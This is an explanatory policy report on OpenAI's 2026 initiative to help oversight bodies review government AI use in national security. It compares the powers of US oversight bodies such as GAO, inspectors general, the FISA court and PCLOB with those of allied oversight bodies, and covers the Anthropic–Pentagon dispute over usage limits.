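# OpenAI's initiative for democratic oversight of AI in national security

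## What OpenAI announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched an initiative to help public institutions oversee how democratic governments use AI for national security. The company promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products, and said it would work with overseers on tools for examining the records of government decisions that involved AI. The plan covers one year. Nearly everything known about it comes from one short text, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026).

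Democratic oversight means review of government conduct by elected officials, courts and public bodies with the legal power to do it. This report calls the institutions with that power oversight bodies. They include legislative committees, audit offices, courts and inspectors general, officials who each investigate a particular agency. National security is hard for these bodies to oversee because so much of the work is secret. Only an authorized reviewer, a person in an oversight body with the legal authority and any necessary security clearance, may see the secret material. OpenAI directed its offer to these reviewers.

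### Language models, agents and their use in national security

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. Further training makes the program follow instructions. A user types a request, perhaps with documents attached (the input), and the model generates a reply (the output). The same model can summarize a report, translate a message or write software. It can also produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer just by looking at those numbers.

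An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. The user gives it a goal. The model generates a command for one of the tools, receives the result as new input, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. A single request can take hundreds of these steps. Suppose an analyst asks an agent which of 4,000 shipping records mention a certain front company. The agent runs a few searches, opens 60 records and returns a paragraph about 12 of them. If the searches missed an alternative spelling of the company's name, the analyst could not tell from the paragraph. The error would be visible only in the list of searches, which is presumably why OpenAI included "tool use" with inputs and outputs when it described the records that reviewers should examine.

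National security agencies are the armed forces, the intelligence services and the civilian bodies that protect a country against attack, sabotage and espionage. OpenAI says AI can help them, for example, to stop cyberattacks, secure critical infrastructure, detect threats earlier and give officials a clearer picture in a crisis. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI demonstrated a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber at an event in Washington in April to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government, including people from national security agencies. OpenAI also has a standing sales program, OpenAI for Government, which offers agencies its most capable models in secure environments and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. The program's first partner was the US Defense Department, in a deal that TechRadar's *OpenAI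 just signed a huge deal with the US government* put at $200 million.

All of the examples in the August text are protective, but OpenAI accepts a wider range of uses. In its July principles for national security work, the company declined to rule out intelligence operations as a category, or offensive military operations. An overseer who took up the August offer might therefore have to review uses much more contentious than those in the examples.

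### Three principles

OpenAI bases its case for the initiative on the speed of AI systems. A system can act on missing or outdated context, or on a badly set objective, so quickly and widely that the mistake spreads before anyone catches it by hand. Traditional oversight is labor-intensive, and OpenAI says it becomes nearly impossible when small teams with "paper-era methods" have to review systems that run at machine speed. The company gave no example or figures to support this claim, but it is plausible. A reviewer who reads 50 records a day gets through about 12,000 in a working year, and an agency whose staff routinely use agents could produce that many in a day.

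The company then set out three principles. One is that AI should strengthen human and institutional judgment, not replace it. Authorized agencies and legally constituted oversight bodies should decide whether government conduct was lawful, appropriate and within the rules. In practice, a tool could flag a record as suspicious, but only a person with a legal mandate could call it a violation.

Another principle is that government use of AI should be "traceable and legible to authorized oversight". OpenAI defined neither word. A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct afterwards the inputs, outputs and tool use behind it, and legible if an authorized reviewer can understand that reconstruction. A complete log of ten thousand machine-generated lines would make a decision traceable, but most lawyers on a committee's staff would not be able to understand it. OpenAI's condition is that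 classified, private and security-sensitive information should stay protected while reviewers gain this understanding. The principle also depends on government agencies, which OpenAI does not control. If an agency keeps no record of what its staff asked an AI system, or refuses to hand the record over, even a well-equipped reviewer has nothing to examine.

The remaining principle is that oversight bodies should themselves use AI, responsibly and within their mandates. OpenAI wrote, "Manual oversight of AI use in government cannot scale." Of the company's claims, this one aligns most closely with its commercial interest, since the remedy is more use of the kind of product it sells. That does not make the claim wrong, but the remedy is in tension with the principle about human judgment. If a tool sorts 100,000 records and shows a reviewer only the 200 that look worst, software has in effect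 cleared the other 99,800. OpenAI says overseers' use of AI should be legible too, but it did not explain in the August text how that would work.

### Four commitments

OpenAI listed four kinds of work for the year ahead. It will look with authorized officials for practical ways that AI tools or technical support could make oversight more effective. It will provide the $5 million to democratic government oversight bodies to help them adopt AI tools responsibly and evaluate them. It and oversight institutions will pilot tools for examining records. It will also consult civil society organizations and technical experts to inform the tools' design and how the company handles the responsibilities that come with them.

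The $5 million is the only sum in the plan, and OpenAI mentioned no cash grant. OpenAI credits are a prepaid balance that the recipient draws down with each request to the company's models. A dollar of credit costs OpenAI less than a dollar, because the company pays only to run the models and forgoes the rest of the list price. Training and technical support are also help in kind. A legislative committee that wanted to hire its own engineer, or to pay for a rival company's model as a cross-check, could not count on the $5 million for that.

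It is also uncertain how much the credits are worth to a recipient. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, dated September 10, OpenAI and the General Services Administration, a US government purchasing agency, announced free licenses and half-price usage for eligible federal, state, local and tribal governments. If OpenAI values the oversight credits at the full list price, a dollar of credits buys usage that an eligible government could already get for 50 cents. At the discounted price, it would buy twice as much. OpenAI has not said publicly which price it uses.

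The pilots, the most distinctive part of the plan, concern AI-assisted decisions, which are decisions an official bases partly on an AI system's output. The tools are supposed to help authorized reviewers examine the relevant inputs, outputs and tool use and work out how the AI affected the outcome. OpenAI added that the tools will be interoperable or model-agnostic (able to work with AI models from different suppliers) "where feasible". That qualification could matter a lot, because a government can buy models from several companies, and a reviewer whose tool handled only OpenAI's records would see only part of what an agency did.

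It is unclear whether the $5 million covers the pilots. OpenAI listed them as a separate item, but a Taiwanese report from the day after the launch, 商傳媒's *運用 AI 監督 AI OpenAI 投入 500 萬美元助攻政府國安監管* (2026), treated them as part of the work the money pays for. Building software that can handle classified records is expensive, so if the pilots draw on the same $5 million, there may be little left for training.

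### Who controls the evidence, and who judges success

OpenAI promised that the participating institutions, not the company, will keep control of "the evidence, outputs, and findings", and that only authorized government officials will have access to them. Presumably, the evidence is the agency records under review, the outputs are the summaries and flags that a tool generates from them, and the findings are the reviewers' conclusions. The rule is sensible, and any oversight body would probably have insisted on it. It does not settle where the tools will run, whether OpenAI's engineers will see any records while they give technical support, or who will hold the log of the reviewers' queries. That log is sensitive because anyone who read it could tell what the overseers were investigating.

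OpenAI wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and that oversight belongs to elected officials and the public institutions established for it. It presented itself as a supplier of technology to those institutions. To show that it accepts scrutiny too, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules under which it reviews advanced models before release and monitors them afterwards. The framework is only loosely comparable to government oversight, because OpenAI wrote it and applies it to itself, whereas an inspector general or a court gets its authority from law and can use it against an agency's wishes.

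OpenAI said it will judge progress by whether authorized reviewers are better able to fulfill their obligations, and whether citizens gain "stronger reasons to trust" that agencies use their AI systems only as they are supposed to. It did not give a baseline or a number for either measure, or name an outside judge. The first would be fairly easy to measure, for instance by timing how long a reviewer takes to reconstruct a decision with and without a pilot tool, or by counting the planted errors that each reviewer finds. OpenAI would need the oversight bodies to share such results, because under its own rule the findings belong to them.

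The measure about trust is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote of stronger *reasons* to trust, so an opinion poll would not be enough. Oversight can also improve without strengthening those reasons. If a reviewer used a pilot tool to uncover widespread misuse of AI in an intelligence service, oversight would have improved, but the public would have less reason than before to believe that the systems are used as intended, at least until the service corrected the misuse. If the findings stay among authorized officials, the public may never learn whether the evidence supports trust.

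### What the announcement leaves out

OpenAI named no legislative committee, inspector general, audit office, court or other partner that had agreed to take part, and no civil society group that had agreed to advise. It also named no countries. The offer is open to "democratic government oversight bodies", including those outside the United States, but the company did not explain how it will decide which governments count as democratic or which of their bodies qualify. A parliamentary committee that answers to voters and a compliance office that answers to the head of a spy agency might both apply. In its July principles, OpenAI listed some criteria for choosing government partners, including individual rights and meaningful oversight, and added that being a US ally is not enough on its own. But those criteria concern the agencies that use its models, and it is unclear whether the company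 will apply them to the agencies' overseers.

OpenAI gave no schedule beyond the single year, and no dates for applications, the first pilot or a public report. It also did not say how the $5 million would be divided among training, technical support and credits, or how many bodies would receive it. If ten bodies shared the sum equally, each would get $500,000 worth of help. If fifty did, each would get $100,000, and if most of that came as credits, a recipient might have a large allowance of model use but hardly anyone to teach its staff how to use it.

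OpenAI disclosed more about a separate grant program on the economic and social effects of AI. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026), published one day before the oversight initiative launched, reported that 14 projects would share $1 million, with up to $1 million more, and that recipients included the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The comparison is a little unfair, because that announcement came at the end of a selection process and the oversight announcement came at the start of one. Oversight bodies may also have to clear a supplier's gift with their lawyers before accepting it, and some will not want to advertise which tools they use. These are reasons to be patient about the names of partners, but they do not explain why OpenAI left out the selection criteria, which it could have published on the first day.

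As of December 6, 2026, there was no public record of a partner, a pilot or a report under the initiative. This is weak evidence of failure, because less than a third of the initiative's first year had passed and work with cleared officials could well be under way privately. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's promises to assess.

During the same months, OpenAI announced related work that was separate from the oversight initiative. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support to cyber defense, 200 times the sum for oversight. In early November, recent items on OpenAI's *Global Affairs* news page, where the August announcement had appeared, covered AI infrastructure and a program called Grid Protectors. On November 2, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to advise on modernizing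 national security with AI, a role that focuses more on adoption than on review. The most similar program was described on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. That program has private assessors scrutinize OpenAI, whereas the August initiative concerns how public bodies scrutinize governments.

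OpenAI also put new people in charge of human rights and its limits on military use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, profiled Sarah Yager, a recent recruit who at first suspected the post might be a public relations stunt but by October described some early success in influencing the technology's safety. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Caroline Zier was now responsible for the company's restrictions on military use (*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such appointments can affect what OpenAI allows its government customers to do, but they don't give an oversight body any new way to find out what those customers actually did.

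### From the military agreement to the initiative

The initiative followed a series of steps that began about six months earlier with a military contract. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the classified systems of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described the terms, including three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On March 2 the two sides amended the contract with more explicit language against the surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the original announcement, according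 to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). On July 8, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) set out general principles for such work, developed with the help of David Kris, an outside national security expert. The principles included an idea that became the basis of the August plan, that OpenAI can help "regulators, auditors, courts, lawmakers, and oversight bodies" build the capacity to oversee AI, including by using AI themselves. On August 18 the company committed $5 million to that idea, with a one-year time frame.

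## Who oversees national security agencies, and with what powers

The US oversight bodies that might take up OpenAI's offer range from an audit office with about 3,500 employees to a privacy board with one remaining member. Their legal powers also vary widely, so how much the software and training could help depends on which body receives them.

### What counts as oversight

An oversight body's legal mandate sets it apart from others who might catch an agency's misconduct. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI agent to search intercepted messages for an American's name without the required approval. The agency's own compliance office might notice and retrain the analyst. The model's supplier might have built a filter that blocks such requests. A regulator of AI companies might ask whether the supplier tested the model properly. An oversight body would ask whether the agency broke the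 law, how often, and who allowed it.

Internal compliance staff often know an agency's systems better than any outsider, but they answer to its leaders, who can close their office. The FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 to improve its compliance with surveillance rules, and closed it in 2025. A supplier's safeguards depend on its contract and on how much of a customer's work it can see. Regulation of AI companies concerns products, and may not cover national security at all. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

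Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, but by law they also report to Congress, and agency heads cannot simply rewrite their findings.

### The two main sets of surveillance rules

Much of US intelligence oversight concerns surveillance. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and requires US phone and internet companies to help. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners are collected too. Analysts can later search the database for an American's name or email address, and most of the argument about the law concerns those searches. A special court reviews the program's rules every year.

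Congress has to keep renewing Section 702. Legis1's *FISA Authority Expires Amid Intelligence Nominee Fight* (2026) reported in June that the law had just expired for the second time in two months, although collection can continue during a lapse under approvals the court has already given.

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers most other intelligence collection, including interception abroad that needs no help from US companies. No court approves this collection. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved, and a president can amend the order alone. If an AI agent searches Section 702 data, a judge has at least reviewed the rules for the search, but if it searches messages from a foreign cable under the executive order, any outside check has to come from Congress, an inspector general or a board that cannot stop the search.

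### Five American bodies

Only the surveillance court can order an agency to stop what it is doing.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Can it order a remedy? | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Each chamber, from its elected members | The chamber, or voters | No, but Congress can change the law or cut funds | Dozens per committee |
| Government Accountability Office | The president, with Senate consent, appoints its head for one 15-year term | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for listed causes | No | 3,500 |
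| Inspectors general | The president, with Senate consent, at the largest agencies | The president, after 30 days' notice to Congress | No | From a few dozen to about 1,700 at the Defense Department |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The chief justice, from sitting federal judges | Congress, by impeachment | Yes | 11 judges and a small legal staff |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with Senate consent, for six-year terms | In dispute | No | Five members and about 25 staff at full strength |

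### Congress

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, and the law requires the president to keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the military. The House Oversight Committee and the Senate's homeland security committee can investigate almost any agency, though they usually defer to the intelligence committees on secret programs. All of these committees can hold hearings, request documents and issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to produce evidence or testify.

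If someone ignores a congressional subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt, but federal prosecutors, who work for the president, decide whether to bring a case. The House committee on the January 6 attack subpoenaed Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, in February 2022. Law360's *Peter Navarro Loses DC Circ. Appeal Of Contempt Conviction* reported in July 2026 that an appeals court had upheld his contempt conviction because Donald Trump never invoked executive privilege (a president's claim to keep some communications confidential) to excuse him. The ruling may deter others, but it came more than three years after the committee had dissolved. It also gives little indication of what would happen to an official with a formal claim of privilege.

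Congress can apply pressure faster through money. According to Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, the defense act for 2026 withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees material they wanted, including unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats. In both disputes, the committees lacked evidence rather than a way to analyze it. A committee with a few dozen staff could use help with 50,000 pages of agency records, but only after it obtains them.

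### The Government Accountability Office and the withheld records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on behalf of Congress. It can demand records from nearly every federal agency and sue if one refuses, but the exceptions fall heavily on national security. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the White House can block some other suits by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. In 2002 a judge threw out GAO's suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that GAO lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Congress strengthened that right in 2017.

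The limits of GAO's access to agency records became clear in September 2026. GAO had tried to review how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump set up in 2025, used its access to computer systems at six agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that GAO could not determine the full extent of DOGE's access or whether the team's work had complied with security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all.

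This is probably the best recent test of OpenAI's premise that overseers mainly lack capacity. GAO is the largest oversight body in the country and employs its own data scientists. With complete access logs, a fairly simple program could have answered its question by listing which accounts opened which systems and when. GAO did not have complete records, so a more powerful program would not have helped.

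The DOGE case doesn't prove that an intelligence service would behave the same way, but an intelligence service would have stronger legal grounds for refusing, since GAO could not sue over much of its work. A system that automatically sent copies of access logs to an outside auditor might have changed the outcome, because nobody would have had to ask for them. The agencies would have had to agree to such a system beforehand, or Congress would have had to require it.

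### Inspectors general

An inspector general can see nearly all of an agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, including contractors. The defense secretary and several other national security chiefs can halt an inspector general's inquiry to protect sensitive operations, but they must then tell Congress. An inspector general makes recommendations in reports, but the agency may reject them.

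In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, reasoning that Trump could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again. The requirement therefore gives Congress warning and a chance to object but offers inspectors general little job security.

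The inspector general offices kept working after the dismissals. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspectors published a finding that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending information about planned strikes from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. This finding against a sitting secretary suggests that the dismissals had not silenced the whole system. Hegseth declined an interview, and the department gave the inspectors only part of the Signal exchange, so they had to rely partly on messages published by *The Atlantic*. Better record-keeping would have helped them a lot, but a tool for analyzing records would not have, and no tool could have reversed Storch's dismissal.

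Inspectors general are a natural audience for OpenAI's training because some already use AI in their work. It is less clear how an office would use the training if its head had reason to expect to be fired after an unwelcome report.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side, although it can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. It approves or refuses individual surveillance orders and reviews the rules for Section 702, including those for searching the data. It can refuse approval until an agency fixes a problem, or order the agency to stop. Its judges keep their lifetime posts on other federal courts, so a president who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss them.

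The court has no investigators, which weakens its oversight. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court had to rely on the government to report its own violations and lacked the capacity to investigate them.

From 2006, a computer system at the National Security Agency (NSA) compared each day's new American phone records with an "alert list" of numbers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had allowed such comparisons only for numbers with a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard. The NSA later conceded that no single person there had understood the whole system. Reggie Walton, a judge on the court, ordered the agency to seek the court's approval for each search until it had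 fixed the problems.

This case supports OpenAI's argument well. Unlike in the GAO review, the overseer had ample authority but too little capacity. The violation was automated and lasted more than two years, and the NSA's own lawyers had misdescribed the system to the court. A program that compared the alert list with the list of approved numbers would have found the mismatch in seconds, and a court with better technical help might have known to ask for that comparison. The comparison would have required both lists, but the court could have ordered the NSA to produce them and acted on the result.

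### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. Its statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2000ee*, lets it see relevant agency records, including classified ones, and interview officials. It cannot subpoena an agency, but a majority of its members can ask the attorney general to subpoena other people and organizations, so it could in principle seek an AI supplier's records. The board publishes analysis and recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them.

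The day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed members of the board to say they must resign within two days or be dismissed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the resulting case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, dates the email to January 21, 2025. Trump then dismissed all three Democrats, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Hendrix (2025) pointed out in *Watching the Watchers* that the dismissals were easy to miss amid the wider upheaval of those weeks. They interrupted one piece of work directly about AI, the members' review of a report on facial recognition at airports, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

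Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The case went to Walton, the former surveillance court judge. In a *Memorandum Opinion* of May 21, 2025, he described the board as independent and nonpartisan, and ruled that Congress had implicitly protected its members from dismissal without cause. The statute's history gives this reading some support. The 2004 law that created the board let members serve at the president's pleasure, and Congress dropped that wording when it rebuilt the board as an independent agency in 2007.

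The government appealed, and on July 1 three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They thought the government would probably win because a president can normally dismiss senior executive officials at will unless Congress very clearly says otherwise, and the board's statute does not. Courts have occasionally inferred protection for officials who decide legal cases, they noted, but the board only analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that the board could not do its job without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still let the dismissals stand during litigation.

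Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeals court then postponed the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator. On June 29, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied, but left room for a narrow exception for bodies that exercise "no part of the executive power".

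Congress might still be able to protect PCLOB's members from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quoted the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. PCLOB does not do this. *The End of the Independent Agency*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, argued that Congress can likely still protect the head of GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch, and the members of some boards that only investigate and report. Its examples did not include PCLOB, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

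But even if Congress has the power to protect the board's members from removal, the court still has to decide whether it did so, and the appeals judges doubted Walton on that point in 2025. Because the board only gives advice, it has a stronger argument that the Constitution permits its independence, but a weaker argument that Congress granted that independence without saying so, since courts have reserved implied protection for officials who decide cases. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the statute, but it would most likely have to override a president's veto.

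The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026. On November 13, James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, that the outcome could affect other agencies. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals panel was considering dismissals at two "obscure government boards", probably including PCLOB.

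A victory for the former members would achieve less now than in 2025. Under Walton's order, Felten could serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but if he returned and Williams stayed, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

### Is independence democratic?

The Supreme Court defends dismissal at will on democratic grounds. It reasons that voters elect the president, who directs executive officials, so an official the president cannot dismiss is not accountable to voters. The appeals judges made the same point about PCLOB, writing that protecting its members from dismissal by the president cuts a link between the people and their elected leader. On this view, Congress, which voters also elect, should check the executive.

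This is a reasonable account of who should run a regulator, but it works less well for a body meant to inform Congress and the public about the president's own surveillance programs. If the president can dismiss its members for an unwelcome report, voters may never get the information they need to hold the president to account. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief urging the appeals court to uphold Walton's ruling. Congress can't easily replace the board with its own committee staff, who are few and have many other duties.

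A quorum rule may discourage a president from emptying the seats of a regulator but not those of a watchdog. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require a minimum number of members before an agency may act, so that a president would gain nothing by emptying its seats. A regulator without enough members could then issue no new rules. PCLOB cannot make formal board findings without a quorum, which a president who dislikes scrutiny may prefer. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) observed of the FTC that nothing now prevents a president from removing the other party's members and leaving their seats vacant.

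### What one member can do

Williams disputed that the dismissals had left the board unable to work. It had operated without a quorum several times before, most recently in 2021 and 2022, and the staff had still produced recommendations on a CIA program. In April 2026 the board published a long staff study, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which listed Williams as the only member. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the board's rules for operating without a quorum dated from October 2024, when it still had one (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

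*A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the study comprehensive and said it made a strong case for renewing the law, including the searches for Americans' information. But Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told people not to be fooled by a report from a board whose other members Trump had "illegally fired".

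In the board's previous major report on Section 702, in 2023, three of the five members, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' communications, with some exceptions. Williams and another Republican disagreed. Trump dismissed all three members of the majority in 2025. Williams may well be right about the searches, and the FBI had tightened its rules in the meantime. But the board's message seems to have changed more because its membership changed than because its ability to analyze evidence did. With a better AI tool, the remaining staff could perhaps have written the 2026 study faster, but they still could not have provided the dissent it lacked.

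### Three allied countries

Some oversight bodies outside the United States have more authority than PCLOB. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads a group of current and former senior judges who, along with a minister, must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Removing the commissioner requires a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as a criminal conviction. The commissioner has several dozen staff and a panel of technical advisers. In 2024, Parliament relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that the intelligence agencies could train AI systems on them. The judges approve the categories of data, so they can block a use of data for AI before it begins.

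Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine almost any national security record held by any federal department, apart from cabinet secrets. The government appoints its members for up to five years and cannot dismiss them at will. The agency has fewer than 100 staff and can only recommend changes. In one review, NSIRA examined how border officials used passenger data, partly by automated means, to select air travelers for closer examination. It found that officials had not documented their choices well enough for anyone to verify that all of them were lawful. Better review tools would not have solved this problem, because NSIRA had access, and perhaps enough analysts, but officials had not created the records it needed. By early 2026, NSIRA was also reviewing how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI.

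The Netherlands has given its overseer more power to impose remedies. The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has a few dozen staff, and the government appoints its members from candidates parliament nominates. In 2022 it examined software that automatically gathers information about people from open sources and leaked data, and concluded that the law lacked adequate safeguards for it. The same year, after a complaint from a digital rights group, it ordered the Dutch services to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long. Since July 2024 it has also been able to halt certain cyber operations in progress, subject to appeal. If an AI tool helped the CTIVD find an illegal dataset sooner, the committee could order the data deleted sooner, whereas PCLOB could only report the discovery.

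### Capacity or authority

Solid evidence supports OpenAI's claim that manual oversight cannot scale. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data in the year to November 2021. One person reading 12,000 search records a year would need more than 280 years to read them all. Justice Department reviewers checked samples instead. AI agents could multiply such searches, because one instruction from an analyst might set off hundreds.

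The following year the count fell by more than 90%. One reason was that a large hacking investigation, responsible for over half the searches, had ended. Another was that the FBI had changed a default setting, so that its staff had to opt in before a search reached Section 702 data. An overseer with the power to insist on such a change can reduce the number of records that anyone has to review.

The rival diagnosis is that oversight bodies mainly lack authority, access and job security for their members. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argued that the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on federal records about individuals, needs wider coverage and independent oversight. Richman (2026), in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*, described a digital rights group's testimony that governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards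 for constitutional rights. Neither proposal is based on a shortage of software.

The American cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly support this diagnosis. Better tools would not have opened the agencies' files to GAO or reinstated anyone Trump dismissed. The strongest examples for OpenAI's case, the NSA's alert list and the FBI's searches, are older, but they are closer to the problem OpenAI describes, in which machines do more than reviewers can follow. Recent cases may understate that problem, because when agencies withhold their records, nobody finds out whether overseers could have coped with them.

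Capacity and authority also affect each other. Vacancies on a board can lead to a shortage of staff. During an earlier period without a quorum, in 2017, the board could not hire anyone because only its chair had that power and the post was vacant, according to POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate*. Congress has since let the remaining members hire by unanimous vote. Expertise can also improve access. A reviewer who understands how an AI agent works will know to ask for the list of its searches as well as its final answer, and an agency will find it harder to satisfy a precise request with a vague summary.

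OpenAI's $5 million is less than 1% of what GAO spends in a year, but more than a third of PCLOB's annual budget when the board was at full strength. Yet PCLOB's main problem is the one the money could do least to fix, because the board needs two more members and OpenAI cannot appoint them. The surveillance court would be a much better match because its judges have secure tenure, its orders are binding and its technical staff is tiny, if a court could properly accept help from a company whose products it may have to consider.

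## Limits set by the company and limits set by law

An oversight body needs a rule to judge an agency's conduct by. When the agency uses a commercial AI model, that rule can come from the supplier or from public law. A supplier can write limits into its contract or build its software to refuse certain requests. Congress can pass a statute, and a department can issue directives to its own staff.

An agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another company, but a statute applies whichever model the agency buys. A directive protects less than a statute because the department that wrote it can rewrite it. If an agency breaks a supplier's terms, the supplier can complain, cut off service or sue. But the agency may not have broken the law, so an overseer who checks legality may have nothing to report.

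OpenAI says that law should settle the largest questions. Its July principles say that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors." OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June, took the same position on AI rules in general. The argument is about legitimacy, since nobody elected OpenAI. It is strong against a company that wants to override a decision of Congress, but weaker where Congress has not decided anything, because the executive branch is then the customer and also writes the rules. The position also suits a company that wants the government's business, since OpenAI can leave a question to Congress and avoid refusing a customer in the meantime.

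### The dispute with Anthropic

Shortly before OpenAI signed with the Department of War, its rival Anthropic had tried to make the government abide by Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his staff to add similar wording to every department contract for AI services.

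Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the military needs it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and within hours OpenAI had its own agreement.

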